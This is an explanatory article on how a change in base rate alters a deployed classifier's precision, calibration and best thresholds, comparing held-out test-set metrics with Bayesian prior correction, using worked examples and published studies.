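# Bayesian prior updating versus a held-out test set when base rates shift in deployed classifiers

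## How a change in base rate alters what a classifier's output means

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as chest X-rays that show pneumonia and those that do not, or fraudulent and honest payments. Most classifiers first compute a score for each case, which is their estimate of the probability that the case belongs to the class of interest, called the positive class. They then compare the score with a threshold that the operator chose. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags a case that scores 0.62 but not one that scores 0.31.

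Before deployment, developers usually measure a classifier's errors on a held-out test set, which consists of labeled cases not used in training. The results describe how the classifier performed on one population with a particular share of positive cases. Statisticians call this share the base rate, epidemiologists call it prevalence, and machine-learning papers often call it the class prior. After deployment, the base rate may be quite different and may keep changing. Some of the test results then still hold and others do not, even though the classifier has not changed.

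One practice is to keep assuming that the test-set frequencies hold in the new setting. The alternative is to use Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for updating a belief on new evidence, to revise the base rate as deployment data come in.

### One classifier at two base rates

Take a test set of 1,000 labelled cases, 100 of them positive, so that the base rate is 10%. The classifier flags 90 of the 100 positives and 45 of the 900 negatives. A table of how often each true class receives each prediction is a confusion matrix:

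| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Negative | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that it does not flag, here 855 out of 900, or 0.95, so the false-positive rate is 0.05. Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are positive, here 90 out of 135, or 67%.

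Sensitivity and specificity each come from a single row of the table, so each concerns one true class. Precision comes from a column, which mixes the two classes, so it depends on how many cases of each there are.

Calibration describes a classifier's scores, not its flags. A classifier is calibrated when its scores match how often cases turn out positive. For example, if 20 test cases score 0.70, about 14 of them should be positive.

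When the same classifier runs where the base rate is 1%, 10,000 cases include 100 positives, and it flags 90 of them, as before. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 negatives, or 495. Of the 585 flags, 90 are correct, so precision drops from 67% to about 15%. Unflagged cases are less likely to be positive than before. In the test set, 10 of 865 were positive, about 1.2%, and in deployment 10 of 9,415 are, about 0.1%.

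### Bayes' rule in its odds form

The arithmetic is simpler in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In this form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, Bayes' rule is one multiplication:

odds of positive after a flag = odds of positive before × (sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity))

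The factor in brackets is the likelihood ratio, the rate at which the classifier flags positives divided by the rate at which it flags negatives. For this classifier it is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. In the test set, the odds that a flagged case is positive are 1/9 × 18, which is 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. In deployment, they are 1/99 × 18, which is 2 to 11, or a probability of 15%.

The odds form is useful because the base rate enters only through the first factor and the classifier's behaviour only through the second. It also gives a quick way to find the base rate above which a flag is more likely right than wrong. With a likelihood ratio of 18, the prior odds must be better than 1 to 18, which means a base rate above about 5.3%.

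*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1980) defines the base-rate fallacy as people's tendency to ignore base rates in favour of information about the individual case, when they should combine the two. Whether classical statistical methods also involve the fallacy is disputed. An operator who reads a deployment flag as 67% likely to be right makes a similar mistake, but uses an out-of-date base rate instead of ignoring base rates.

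A change in base rate alters what a score means, just as it does for a flag. Stucchio, a practitioner who has built fraud detectors, gives a disease example in which treatment is worth its risks for any patient with more than a 5.26% chance of being ill. At a base rate of 1%, a raw score of 0.65 means a 5.26% chance, so the clinic treats everyone who scores 0.65 or more. An outbreak then raises the base rate to 10%. A patient who scores 0.65 now has a nearly 40% chance of being ill, and the clinic fails to treat many patients below the old cut-off who should be treated. Prior correction addresses this by rescaling scores from the old base rate to the new one.

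### Where base rates move

Influenza is a good case because CDC, the US public health agency, publishes weekly the share of specimens at clinical laboratories that test positive for flu. The share was 0.51% in week 40 of 2025, around the start of October, and 31.68% in week 52, at the end of December. For a classifier that runs on those same specimens, this is close to the base rate, although the laboratory tests make some errors. The share doesn't measure how many Americans have flu, because doctors decide whom to swab. A classifier with the sensitivity and specificity of the example would have a precision of about 8% in that October week and about 89% in the December one. CDC's *Rapid Diagnostic Testing for Influenza* warns laboratory directors that false positives are more likely at the beginning and end of the season, and false negatives at its height.

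A classifier can itself change the base rate. Stucchio describes a fraud detector that worked so well that fraudsters gave up. In his deliberately rounded figures, fraud fell from 10% of attempted transactions to 1%. The detector still caught half of all fraud and flagged about 5.5% of honest transactions, but because fraud was rarer, its precision fell from 50% to 8%, which made it look broken.

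The gap can also exist from the first day, because positives are often rare and expensive to find, so developers collect more of them for the test set than a random sample would hold. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a report on a competition to detect early cancer in patients with Barrett's oesophagus, lists sample selection and season among the common causes of changed prevalence, and notes that common development workflows do not deal with it well enough.

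Testing classifiers at the wrong base rate can lead a buyer to choose the wrong one. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, recomputes precision at a base rate of 1%, a plausible figure for synthetic images in a general content stream. One detector alone has 57% precision, while an ensemble of several detectors has 13% because its false-positive rate is 9.4 times higher. This reverses the practical conclusion of the study's earlier comparison. At that base rate, nearly nine in ten of the ensemble's alerts to a moderation team would be false.

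All of these precision figures come out of the formula, and it is fair to ask how well the formula does against reality. In most deployments nobody can check, since nobody knows which flags are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found a setting where the truth is on public record. Their detector scans the price of S&P 500 futures for sudden moves, in order to pick out scheduled economic announcements, and official calendars show which of its detections are real. They ran it on three pools of candidate times:

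| Pool | Base rate | Detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 100% | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (payroll figures) | 82% | 122 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 (inflation figures) | about 10% | 596 | 18% |

Averaging the precision of the two pools with high base rates would give an estimate of 95.5% for the business-day pool, more than five times the true precision of 18.3%. Bayes' rule gave 17.7%.

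That last match makes the method look a little more accurate than it is, because Huang and colleagues used the business-day pool's own sensitivity in the formula, which an operator without labels would not have. Their counts imply a sensitivity of 0.90 on the Federal Reserve calendar and only about 0.66 on the business days. With 0.90, the formula gives about 23% for the business days, which is a noticeable miss but still far better than 95.5%. The pool with a base rate of 100% contains no negatives, so a test there cannot measure the false-positive rate, the number that matters most when positives are rare.

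### Three kinds of shift

The running example assumed that only the base rate changed, but other things can change too. Here x is the input (the X-ray, the transaction record) and y is the true class.

- Label shift: the base rates p(y) change, while the cases within each class, p(x|y), keep the same distribution. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still in use during a January outbreak, when there are far more cases but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray.
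- Covariate shift: the inputs p(x) change, while the probability of each class given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. In a textbook example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a model that learned cats and dogs from photographs has to classify cartoons.
- Concept shift: the relation between inputs and classes itself changes. When psychiatrists revise the diagnostic criteria for a mental illness, the same symptoms can receive a different label.

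A changed base rate alone does not show whether label shift or covariate shift has occurred. Suppose a clinic moves to a district with younger patients and its classifier scores patients by age alone. If the risk at each age is the same as before, the disease becomes rarer among its patients but every score is still right. This is covariate shift, and rescaling the scores to fit the lower base rate would make them wrong. Lipton and colleagues give an example of label shift. If cough were the only input, the probability of pneumonia given a cough could rise substantially in an epidemic, and a model that held that probability fixed would be wrong for every coughing patient. Its scores would need rescaling to fit the new base rate.

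People usually choose between label shift and covariate shift by asking whether the class causes the input or the input determines the class. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) reserves label shift, which it calls prior probability shift, for the first kind of problem, as when a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift for the second. This test is helpful but not decisive. The paper uses credit card fraud as an example of an input that determines the class, because a user's behaviour makes the transaction fraudulent, but Stucchio treats fraud as label shift. Label shift is the right description if half the fraudsters leave and the rest behave as before, whichever way the causation runs. It is the wrong one if the clumsy fraudsters leave and the skilled ones stay, because the remaining fraud no longer looks like the fraud in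 the test set.

Adjusting a classifier using unlabelled data requires some assumption about how the data have shifted. Tasche (2026) states in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* that when the new data have no labels and the kind of shift is unrestricted, neither the labels nor even their distribution can be meaningfully predicted. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of every cat becoming a "dog" overnight and every dog a "cat". The images would look the same as before, so no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the swap.

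### What each approach carries into deployment

The base rate, sensitivity and specificity determine every cell of a two-class confusion matrix with counts given as shares of the total. Relying on the held-out test set alone carries all three into deployment, along with the 67% precision and the unadjusted scores. Updating the prior keeps the sensitivity and specificity but replaces the 10% base rate with another value.

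Prior updating therefore does not replace the held-out test set. Lipton and colleagues estimate the new base rate from a confusion matrix, computed on labelled data, and the classifier's outputs on unlabelled new cases. The method in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) also needs a labelled validation set besides the unlabelled cases, but it uses the whole range of scores instead of the flags alone. Its key assumption is that the scores of positive cases follow the same distribution in both sets, as do the scores of negative cases. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* makes a similar assumption for diagnostic tests when it tells clinicians to regard sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable", though it concedes that in practice they can vary with prevalence. The futures detector's sensitivity varied in this way, from 0.90 in one pool to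 0.66 in another.

Prior updating also carries over the test set's sampling error, so precision remains uncertain even when the new base rate is known exactly. The specificity of 0.95 in the example was estimated from 900 negatives, so its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. At a 1% base rate, precision would be 13% if the true specificity were 0.94 and 19% if it were 0.96.

Both approaches use the same test-set results but differ on the base rate. Bayesian updating replaces the test set's base rate with one that might come from an outside count such as the CDC's, from the classifier's own output on unlabelled cases, or from newly collected true labels for a random sample of deployment cases. The replacement might be a single number or a probability distribution over possible base rates. When the base rate has shifted and may shift again, an operator needs to know which test-set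 numbers still apply, what should replace the others, and how often the resulting statements about individual cases and the whole population will be right.

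## Which test-set results still hold when the base rate changes

Results on a held-out test set estimate how a classifier behaves on the population from which the cases were sampled. These estimates can mislead an operator if the sample is unrepresentative by chance or if the deployment population is different. Confidence intervals account for chance variation in sampling but not for a difference in population. If the populations differ only in base rate, however, some of the estimates still hold.

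### The confidence interval for an error rate

In the running example, the classifier left 855 of 900 negatives unflagged. If those 900 are independent draws from one population, the number left unflagged follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 900 tosses of a biased coin. The estimated specificity for that population is 0.95, with a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 900), or about 0.0073. The textbook 95% interval, known as the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 93.6% to 96.4%.

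*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares the coverage of 95% confidence intervals, which is how often they contain the true value over repeated samples. The Wald interval's coverage is consistently below 95%, especially with small samples and rates near 100%, while the Wilson interval's is usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every value that an exact binomial test would not reject, which guarantees coverage of at least 95%, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains. For 855 out of 900, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 93.4% to 96.3%, so the choice of method hardly matters. For the sensitivity, 90 out of 100, it runs from 82.4% to 95.1%, more than four times as wide, because the test set has so few positives. With very small samples, an interval can be too wide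 to be of much use. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with ten participants and an accuracy of 70%, where the interval runs from 35% to 93%.

All of these calculations need the test cases to be independent draws from the population of interest. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, a study of confidence intervals across 24 medical imaging tasks. They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to submit confidence intervals with the performance figures of AI-enabled devices.

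An interval can meet all of these standards and still be wrong about precision in deployment. On the test set, the classifier was right on 90 of its 135 flags, which gives a 95% Wilson interval for precision of 58% to 74%. At a base rate of 1% in deployment, precision is about 15%. A larger test set would narrow the interval around 67% without bringing it closer to 15%.

The interval for specificity uses only the negatives in the test set. It applies in deployment only if the negatives there are like those in the test set, regardless of the number of positives. Likewise, the interval for sensitivity applies only if the positives in deployment are like those in the test set. Both conditions hold by definition under label shift.

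### Why some metrics move and others do not

Write π for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. As shares of all cases, the true positives are π·Se, the missed positives π·(1 − Se), the false alarms (1 − π)·(1 − Sp) and the correctly unflagged negatives (1 − π)·Sp. Every common metric is some combination of these four quantities:

- sensitivity = π·Se ÷ [π·Se + π·(1 − Se)] = Se
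- accuracy = π·Se + (1 − π)·Sp
- precision = π·Se ÷ [π·Se + (1 − π)·(1 − Sp)]
- F1 = 2π·Se ÷ [π·Se + π + (1 − π)·(1 − Sp)]

Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the base rate π, because π cancels in the formula for sensitivity and 1 − π cancels in the formula for specificity. The base rate remains in the formulas for precision, accuracy and F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Prati and de Faria (2026) prove this for any two-class classifier in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, and add that accuracy is independent of the base rate only when sensitivity and specificity are equal.

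The table applies the formulas to the running example. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the true and predicted classes.

| Metric | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% (the test set) | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
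| Accuracy | 0.925 | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| MCC | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Accuracy rises slightly as precision falls sharply, so an operator who watched only accuracy would see nothing wrong. At a base rate of 1%, a rule that never flags anybody is also 99% accurate, compared with the classifier's 95%. Accuracy is still the usual choice. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*, used a language model to search 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy had more than a 50% share at two of them. In their analysis, accuracy measures the quality of decisions only when both kinds of error are equally harmful, the base rate matches deployment, and the people affected agree about the trade-offs.

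The ROC curve also stays the same under label shift, because it plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and neither depends on the base rate. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, therefore doesn't change either. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) extends the result to populations with several groups, where each group's curve stays the same even if the groups' base rates change by different amounts.

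This matters for fairness audits. If sensitivity and false-positive rates are equal across groups, they will stay equal under this kind of shift. Equal flag rates generally will not, because the share of people flagged is π·Se + (1 − π)·(1 − Sp). In the running example, that share drops from 13.5% to about 5.9% when the base rate goes from 10% to 1%. Asiaee and Aryan prove that, for a classifier with any skill, flag rates stay equal across a shift only if the groups' base rates change in one particular proportion.

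With more than two classes, specificity can change when the class proportions change, even if the classifier treats each class exactly as before. Prati and de Faria give an example with classes A, B and C, in which the classifier mistakes a quarter of the Cs for A but none of the Bs. Half the cases are As throughout. When the Cs grow from a quarter of all cases to three eighths, at the expense of the Bs, the specificity for A drops from 0.875 to about 0.81. Each full row of the confusion matrix, which gives how often a true A, B or C receives each prediction, stays fixed. An operator with a multi-class problem should therefore carry over the rows and avoid pooling everything that is "not A" into one group.

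### Scores and tuned thresholds

Calibration fails under label shift because the mix of positives and negatives at each score changes. In the earlier example, 14 of the 20 test cases that scored 0.70 were positive. If the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, positives become a tenth as common and negatives 1.1 times as common. A deployment sample the size of the test set would then contain on average 1.4 positives and 6.6 negatives with that score, so about 17% of cases scoring 0.70 would be positive.

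AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Baygin and colleagues constructed three sets of probabilities that all had an AUC of 0.825 but had calibration slopes of 2.08, 1.04 and 0.52. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 0.52 means the scores are far too extreme.

A threshold tuned on the old scores also fails, as the clinic's did in Stucchio's outbreak example. For a calibrated score, the threshold that minimizes expected cost depends only on the costs of the two errors. If a missed positive costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1 in 21, or about 0.05. After the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, the old scores are too high, and the best threshold on them rises to about 0.35. An operator who keeps 0.05 will flag many people for whom follow-up costs more than it is worth.

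Fixed thresholds can also distort comparisons between methods. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), positives were more common in the new diabetes population than in the source data. At a threshold of 0.5, a new method appeared to beat its baseline by 0.089 in F1, with a confidence interval well above zero. The advantage disappeared once the baseline's threshold was also chosen on the source data. The two methods had shown no difference in AUC.

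The distinction between the two kinds of metric is also useful for monitoring. Many drift detectors track the overall error rate, so they can raise an alarm when only the base rate has changed. Prati and de Faria instead tracked the error rate within each true class on synthetic data and four real datasets, and found that label shift caused no excess false alarms. Their method needs true labels for deployment cases, even if they arrive late, and many operators don't have them.

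### What experiments on medical classifiers found

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Patrick Godau and colleagues tested classifiers for 30 medical imaging tasks on development sets with equal numbers of every class, then applied them to deployment sets in which the ratio between the classes ranged from 1 to 10. Accuracy, F1 and MCC differed from their test-set values, as the formulas predict. With ten negatives for each positive, the running example's classifier would go from an F1 of 0.92 on a balanced set to 0.75, and from an MCC of 0.85 to 0.73, while its accuracy would rise from 92.5% to 94.5%. Thresholds tuned on the balanced data also did not transfer to the deployment sets. When the researchers recalibrated the classifiers for the deployment base rates, expected cost, which weights each kind of error by how much harm it does, fell by an average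 of 25%. They also surveyed 53 papers on image classification, and only one mentioned recalibration.

This is an early result, and the 25% is not a forecast. The researchers set the class ratios themselves, so the base rate was the main thing that changed, whereas a real move to another hospital usually changes the patients and the equipment as well. The ratios also went only as high as ten to one, which with two classes means a base rate of 9%, while the flu positivity rate described earlier went as low as 0.51%. The longer journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025), uses the same 30 tasks and reaches the same conclusions about calibration, thresholds and performance estimates. It mainly adds evidence that the deployment base rates can be estimated from data without new labels.

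Results from real moves between hospitals are less clear-cut. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested a public model that detects heart disease from electrocardiograms on 45,878 patients at a different hospital, in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*. Its AUC for any structural heart disease was 0.790, compared with 0.820 on its own benchmark. Its scores for individual conditions were far too high. The average score for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was 40%, but 5% of patients had it.

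The scores were wrong before the model reached the new hospital, so the hospital's base rates did not cause the error. On the model's own benchmark, the average score for aortic stenosis was 34%, again with a base rate of about 5%. The scores behaved roughly as though each condition affected half of all patients. Adjusting them with the base rates in the model's training data, without any outcomes from the new hospital, removed most of the error. A test set with the right base rate would therefore have exposed the problem before deployment if somebody had checked calibration as well as AUC.

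*AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* reports that its classifier kept its AUC on an outside dataset, but its expected calibration error, the average gap between scores and observed frequencies, rose from 0.12 to 0.21. The gap was largest for the two rarest diagnoses in the new data, and precision for one of them, heart attack, was 18%.

Base rates do not explain every drop, however. *Systematic benchmark of reduced-lead configurations for 12-lead ECG reconstruction* compares two collections of electrocardiograms in which heart attacks make up 25.1% and 4.3% of cases. F1 for heart attack was much lower in the second collection, as expected from its lower base rate. But F1 for hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle, was also lower there, even though the condition was almost twice as common (23.5% against 12.2%). With sensitivity and specificity fixed, a higher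 base rate raises F1, so something else must have changed. One possible cause, according to the paper, is that the two collections define the diagnosis differently.

### Reweighting the test set to another base rate

A held-out test set is more useful than these failures suggest. If the shift is a label shift, the set's labelled cases are enough to compute every metric at any base rate. The mistake is to report those metrics at the test set's own base rate.

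Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, builds this into the choice of metric. Expected cost for two classes is

expected cost = π × (1 − Se) × cost of a missed positive + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp) × cost of a false alarm

The error rates come from the test set, and π can be whatever base rate the operator expects in use. Ferrer recommends dividing the resulting cost by the cost of the best rule that ignores the input, such as flagging nobody. A value above 1 means the operator would do better without the classifier. F1 in its usual form doesn't let the operator choose the base rate this way. Ferrer argues that F1 scores from datasets with different base rates are effectively different metrics, because the base rate changes the weight on each kind of error. Ferrer (2025) repeats the argument against F1 and MCC in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*.

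Here is the running example again, with a missed positive counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The figures are total losses per 1,000 cases, where each false alarm counts as 1.

| Base rate | Use the classifier | Flag nobody | Flag everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 54 | 40 | 998 |
| 1% | 70 | 200 | 990 |
| 10% | 245 | 2,000 | 900 |
| 30% | 635 | 6,000 | 700 |
| 50% | 1,025 | 10,000 | 500 |

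The classifier is worth using at base rates between about 0.3% and 32%. Below 0.3%, it produces too many false alarms for each case it finds. Above 32%, the positives it misses do more harm than flagging everybody would. A different threshold would widen the range. This table is more useful to a buyer than "94.5% accurate", and it needs no labels beyond the original 1,000.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) do the same thing by weighting each case in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. To move a test set from a base rate of 10% to one of 1%, they give each positive a weight of 0.1 and each negative a weight of 1.1. The 90 correct flags then count as 9 and the 45 false ones as 49.5, so precision is again 15%. They also rescale the scores, as the next section explains, so that the weighted accuracy describes a classifier adapted to the new base rate.

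Operators rarely know the new base rate exactly, so Flores and colleagues propose averaging performance over a range of possible rates. Experts set the lower and upper bounds, and the average is weighted evenly over the log odds between them. If the bounds are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, for example, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000 and half above. Weighting the base rates themselves evenly would put about 90% of the weight above 1 in 1,000.

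AUC is an average of accuracy over base rates when the scores are calibrated. But the classifier's own scores determine which base rates are included and how they are weighted, so comparing two classifiers by AUC can mean averaging their accuracy over different base rates. AUC also doesn't measure calibration. In a public sample of intensive-care records, a model that predicts death in hospital had a clearly higher AUC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, yet its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for the African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for the Caucasian patients. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for conclusions about the full dataset, but it shows how AUC can mislead.

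Reweighting can make the estimated loss imprecise. At a base rate of 30%, nearly all of the classifier's loss comes from missed positives, and the estimate of how many it misses rests on just 10 cases. Across the 95% interval for sensitivity, the loss per 1,000 cases runs from about 330 to about 1,090. Flagging everybody gives a loss of 700, so we can't tell from this test set which is better. A developer who expects high base rates should collect more positives, and one who expects very low base rates should collect more negatives, because false alarms then dominate the loss.

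Reweighting also requires sensitivity and specificity to stay the same in deployment, which they do not always do, and it requires a base rate. Flores and colleagues list this second requirement among the limitations of their own method, which assumes that the deployment base rates are known, though in practice they may be uncertain or drift. A range is easier to provide than a single value, but somebody still has to set the bounds. If they run from 0.1% to 10%, the classifier in the table is worth using in one part of the range and a waste of money in the other. The test set cannot narrow the bounds, because its 10% base rate reflects how many positive cases the developers chose to collect. The base rate among next month's patients has to come from another source.

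## Correcting a score for a new base rate with Bayes' rule

A score combines evidence about one case with the base rate of some population. Prior correction replaces the old base rate in the score with a new one. It requires no retraining or access to the classifier's internals. We assume for now that the operator knows the new base rate.

### Dividing the old odds out and multiplying the new ones in

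If a score is calibrated at the old base rate, Bayes' rule in its odds form splits it into two factors:

odds of the score = old prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is how many times more often the case's input occurs among positives than among negatives. The classifier doesn't report it, but anyone who knows the old base rate can recover it by division. Multiplying by the new prior odds then gives the corrected score, still in odds:

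new odds = odds of the score ÷ old prior odds × new prior odds

Suppose a classifier calibrated at a base rate of 10% gives a patient's X-ray a 0.70 probability of disease. The odds for that score are 7 to 3 and the prior odds are 1 to 9, so dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 21. At a base rate of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the same X-ray gives odds of 21 to 99. That is a probability of 0.175, so the patient is probably healthy.

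Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves the two-class result as a single formula. With p for the old score, b for the old base rate and b′ for the new one,

new score = b′ × (p − p·b) ÷ (b − p·b + b′·p − b·b′)

The numbers above give 0.0063 ÷ 0.036, again 0.175. Elkan's proof uses only the ratio of an input's frequencies in the two classes, so the correction works even though nobody can estimate the probability of one particular X-ray within either class.

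In log odds, the correction adds the same constant to every score, so the order of the scores stays the same. Count Bayesie's *Prior Probability in Logistic Regression* uses a model that predicts good cups of coffee, trained when one cup in ten was good. The brewer has since improved to one in two. The model gives a new recipe a probability of 0.3, which is −0.85 in log odds. Adding 2.2, the change in the base rate's log odds, gives 1.35, or a probability of 0.79.

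For more than two classes, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, multiply each class's score by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescale so that the results add up to 1:

new score for class i = (score i × new rate i ÷ old rate i) ÷ (sum of the same product over all classes)

Suppose 60% of a clinic's coughing patients used to have colds, 30% flu and 10% pneumonia, and an outbreak changes this to 30%, 60% and 10%. A classifier trained before the outbreak gives one patient scores of 0.50 for a cold, 0.30 for flu and 0.20 for pneumonia. Multiplying each score by the new base rate divided by the old one gives 0.25, 0.60 and 0.20. These add up to 1.05, and dividing by that total gives corrected scores of 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19. Flu is now the most likely diagnosis. The pneumonia score drops slightly, although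 pneumonia is as common as before, because the multiplication adds more to flu's score than it takes from the cold's.

Saerens and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of two classes, then applied it to sets in which the share of one class ranged from 10% to 90%. Correcting the scores with the true base rates raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% when that share was 10%, and from 88.5% to 92.0% when it was 90%. At 40%, accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 90.6%. The conditions were close to ideal, since the researchers drew every set from the same two distributions and changed only the class proportions.

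### Moving the threshold instead

An operator who needs only flags can leave the scores alone and move the threshold, because both methods flag exactly the same cases. If t is the threshold for corrected scores, the matching threshold on the old scores is

odds of the old-score threshold = odds of t × old prior odds ÷ new prior odds

When the base rate drops from 10% to 1%, the old prior odds are 11 times the new ones. A threshold of 0.5 on the corrected scores is therefore equivalent to odds of 11 to 1 on the old scores, or a threshold of 0.92. The threshold of 1 in 21 from the earlier cost example becomes odds of 11 to 20, or a threshold of 0.35. With several classes, the equivalent method multiplies each class's score by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one and picks the largest result.

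Sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold, so the running example's 0.90 and 0.95 no longer apply at the new threshold. The operator has to measure both again there on the test set, which requires no new labels.

Elkan shows that changing the mix of classes in the training data can have the same effect. To make a method with a built-in threshold of 0.5 act as though its threshold were 1 in 21, a developer would keep one training negative in 20. But Elkan advises against this because it changes the results of standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners very little, and recommends training on the data as they are and computing decisions from the probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) points out another drawback, that the developer must retrain for every new set of base rates.

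### The score must be calibrated at the old base rate

The derivation assumes a calibrated score, but neural networks often produce overconfident scores, which are closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies justify. The table shows a hypothetical overconfident classifier as the base rate falls from 10% to 1%.

| Score | Share positive at 10% | Corrected score at 1% | Share positive at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
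| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.175 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

In the last row, the correction increases the error from 9 percentage points to 45, although the odds are 11 times too high both before and after. At the old base rate, the error in odds hardly mattered, because odds of 99 to 1 and 9 to 1 both justify treatment. At the new base rate, the true odds are slightly below even, but the corrected score still indicates near certainty.

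The usual remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a network's log odds by one constant. Dividing by about 2.1 would correct the whole table. But Sipka and colleagues report that earlier researchers found temperature scaling unsuitable before prior correction, possibly because it leaves the scores of whole classes too high or too low. A version that also adds a constant for each class worked better. This makes sense because a constant error in a class's log odds has the same effect as a wrong old base rate.

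The old base rate is the one at which the scores are calibrated, which may differ from the test set's rate. If the 0.70 came from a network trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives and never recalibrated, the old prior odds are 1 to 1, and the corrected score at a base rate of 1% is about 0.023, not 0.175. The heart-disease model described earlier had scores of this kind.

Estimating the old base rate from a model's parameters can give the wrong value. Count Bayesie takes it from the intercept of a fitted logistic regression and gets 86%, in a simulation where 90% of the training cases were positive. Correcting with 86% instead of 90% makes the odds of every corrected score about 1.5 times too high, so the share of positives in the training data is the better figure to use.

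Flores and colleagues argue, though, that if the base rate stays within a known range, scores need to be calibrated only in the corresponding range. If the threshold is 1 in 21 and the base rate will stay between 1% and 10%, the matching thresholds on the old scores lie between 0.05 and 0.35. If a score is 0.99 but should be 0.90, both values are above that range, so the error doesn't change whether the case is flagged. It would still mislead a doctor who reads the score as a probability.

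### The cases within each class must stay the same

Prior correction also relies on label shift, because it applies the old population's likelihood ratio to the new one. Saerens and colleagues state this as a sampling rule that developers may choose training cases by class but not by features. A developer who collects all the positives from an intensive care unit breaks the rule, since the milder cases in an ordinary clinic will look different.

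Every class must also have occurred in the old data, a requirement that *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) lists separately. If a disease had an old base rate of zero, the formula divides by zero and cannot produce a score for it at any new base rate.

Under covariate shift, the correction does harm, as in the earlier example of the clinic with younger patients. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), which studies how to estimate base rates with classifiers, explains that label shift leaves the distribution of scores within each class unchanged, while covariate shift can leave the calibration curve unchanged.

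An operator who knows the new base rate but doubts that the shift is a label shift can use a weaker correction, which adjusts the scores until their average equals the known base rate (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021, *Shift Happens*). If the base rate is exact and the average was not already right, adding the same amount to every score to reach that average always lowers the Brier score (the mean squared difference between scores and outcomes), whatever kind of shift has occurred. Addition can push some scores below zero, which the paper's bounded methods avoid. In the paper's experiments, an approximate base rate usually still helped. The guarantee covers only the average loss, so an individual patient's score may get worse.

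The average is also a check on the prior correction. If both conditions hold, the corrected scores of a large batch should average to the new base rate. If the operator has corrected to 1% and the scores average 3%, there is a problem with the calibration, the within-class condition or the 1% estimate.

### What kind of belief change this is

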